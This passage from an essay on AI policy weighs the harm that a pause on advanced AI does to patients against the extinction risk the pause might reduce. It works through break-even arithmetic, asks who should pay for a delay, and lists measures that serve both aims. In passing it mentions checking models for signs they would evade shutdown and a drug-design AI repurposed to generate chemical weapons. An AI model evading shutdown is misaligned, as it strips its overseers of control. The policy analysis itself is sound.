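Another problem is that the model measures danger by the expected share of people killed. A 97% chance of killing everyone therefore counts the same as certainly killing 97% of people and giving the rest 1,400 years each. Almost nobody would allow a company to do the second, even if it chose the victims by a fair lottery. So higher life expectancy alone can't make a launch permissible.

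The argument on behalf of the poor also assumes that they would get the medicine. Effective combinations of HIV drugs became available in rich countries in 1996, but ten years later most Africans who needed them still did not have them. Suppose a poor patient has only a one-in-ten chance of getting a treatment that would extend her remaining life from 40 years to 60. If AI succeeds, she can expect 42 years on average, so launching it benefits her only if the risk of extinction is below about 5%. If she were certain to get the treatment, the limit would be 33%. If the treatment gave her 1,400 years, even a one-in-ten chance of getting it would justify a much larger risk. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed lifespan, which is the most speculative number in the paper.

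These objections defeat the case for rushing, but patients would still lose out from a delay. People who support one have to show that its benefits justify that loss.

### When a year's delay breaks even

Suppose a one-year delay means that 10 million people die whom AI-made medicine would have saved. Suppose it also cuts the risk of extinction by half a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, the cut saves 40 million lives on average, four times as many as the delay costs. If *D* is the number of lives the delay costs and *N* is the number of people alive, the delay breaks even when it cuts the risk by

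$$\frac{D}{N}$$

| Lives lost in a one-year delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0125 percentage points |
| 10 million | 0.125 points |
| 62 million | 0.78 points |

The last row includes every death in the world in a year, which is more than any medicine could prevent. The first two rows are guesses, because nobody knows how quickly AI will produce cures or how long clinical trials will take.

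If 10 million is about right, whether the delay does more good than harm depends on how dangerous AI is. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, the delay has to remove only one-eightieth of that risk to offset its harm. For the sceptical forecasters, who put it at 0.12%, the delay would do more harm than good even if it removed the risk completely.

Counting years of life instead of lives makes delay easier to justify if the new medicine would extend patients' lives only modestly. If it would give each patient 10 more years, while extinction would take 40 from the average person, the break-even point falls from 0.125 points to about 0.03. Radical life extension would remove this advantage, because patients who died waiting would lose as many years as people killed by extinction. Counting future generations in full would make almost any delay that reduced the risk worthwhile, but doing so has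 its own problems.

A delay can also make things worse. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, including work moving to secret military projects and a temporary pause turning into a permanent ban. Suppose a delay would lead to 10 million deaths, and would either cut the risk by half a percentage point or, if it backfires, raise it by the same amount. It is then worth trying only if the chance of backfiring is below 37.5%. Supporters of a pause therefore need evidence about how it would work in practice as well as evidence that AI is dangerous.

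Averages also leave out a moral difference. A company that launches a dangerous system imposes a risk of death on everyone, whereas a government that delays it leaves patients with the diseases they already have. The government must still justify the delay, since it is blocking help that might otherwise have come. But a patient's claim to treatment doesn't include a right to risk everyone else's life.

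### Who should pay for the delay

Developers can't demand compensation for profits they could have made only by endangering others. Patients, electricians who build data centres and university researchers who own a few dozen chips have not put others at comparable risk, and a fair policy would not leave them to bear their losses alone.

Restrictions on chips could be especially unfair to poor countries. If the United States and China agreed to a worldwide limit, they would keep their existing chips and their most advanced systems. A country such as Malawi, which did almost nothing to create the danger, would have to accept a limit on an industry it never had the chance to build. It might also pay more for the chips its hospitals and farms needed.

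The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries extra years to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals, and richer countries paid into a fund to help them switch. A treaty on AI could follow this precedent by offering poorer countries cheap access to models that inspectors considered safe and setting aside computing power for research on tropical diseases and crops. It could also give these countries a vote on when the limits should change.

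The money could come from a levy on the largest AI companies. At $4,000 a life, saving 10 million people would cost $40 billion. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so mosquito nets alone couldn't save that many, and much of the money would have to go to more expensive treatments. Even then, saving a child in Malawi wouldn't compensate a cancer patient in Ohio. She couldn't collect a payment after her death, so whatever the government owes her has to reach her during the delay, for example through more funding for ordinary cancer research and easier entry to clinical trials.

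Medical AI could also continue under a carefully limited exemption. Swoboda and colleagues describe a system that researchers built to design medicines and then easily repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. A laboratory that uses AI to invent molecules therefore needs far more supervision than a hospital that uses it to read scans.

Häggström's call for majority consent doesn't remove the need for compensation, because a majority of healthy voters could approve a long delay that harms the dying. People desperate for a cure could also approve a launch that was a terrible gamble for everyone else. Whoever makes the decision should hear from patients and poor countries before fixing the length of a pause, and should publish an estimate of how much the pause will harm them.

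### Measures that help both

With better medicine, fewer people would die while waiting for safer AI. Bostrom gives the example of a breakthrough, made without superintelligence, that would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of dying than they now face in ten years. Anyone who wants a long pause should therefore also want generous funding for medical research.

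Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens protects people from ordinary epidemics as well as engineered ones. Independent testers who already have access to a model can check whether it discriminates against job applicants as well as look for signs that it would evade shutdown. Inspectors who count a data centre's chips could also record its water and electricity use, which would help the neighbours whose complaints Lennard thinks the industry would rather avoid.

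Bostrom notes that some protections for workers, such as taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay people off, would probably also slow AI down, even if legislators passed them for other reasons. Such laws might preserve some of the bargaining power that people would lose in gradual disempowerment. They could also raise prices or keep people in jobs that no longer need doing, so governments would also have to judge them by their effects on workers and customers.

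Some measures, such as providing mosquito nets to prevent malaria or researching how to contain a misaligned AI, help people today or reduce existential risk, but not both. A government that funded only measures serving both purposes would neglect some of the best ways to serve either, so it needs a separate budget for each.
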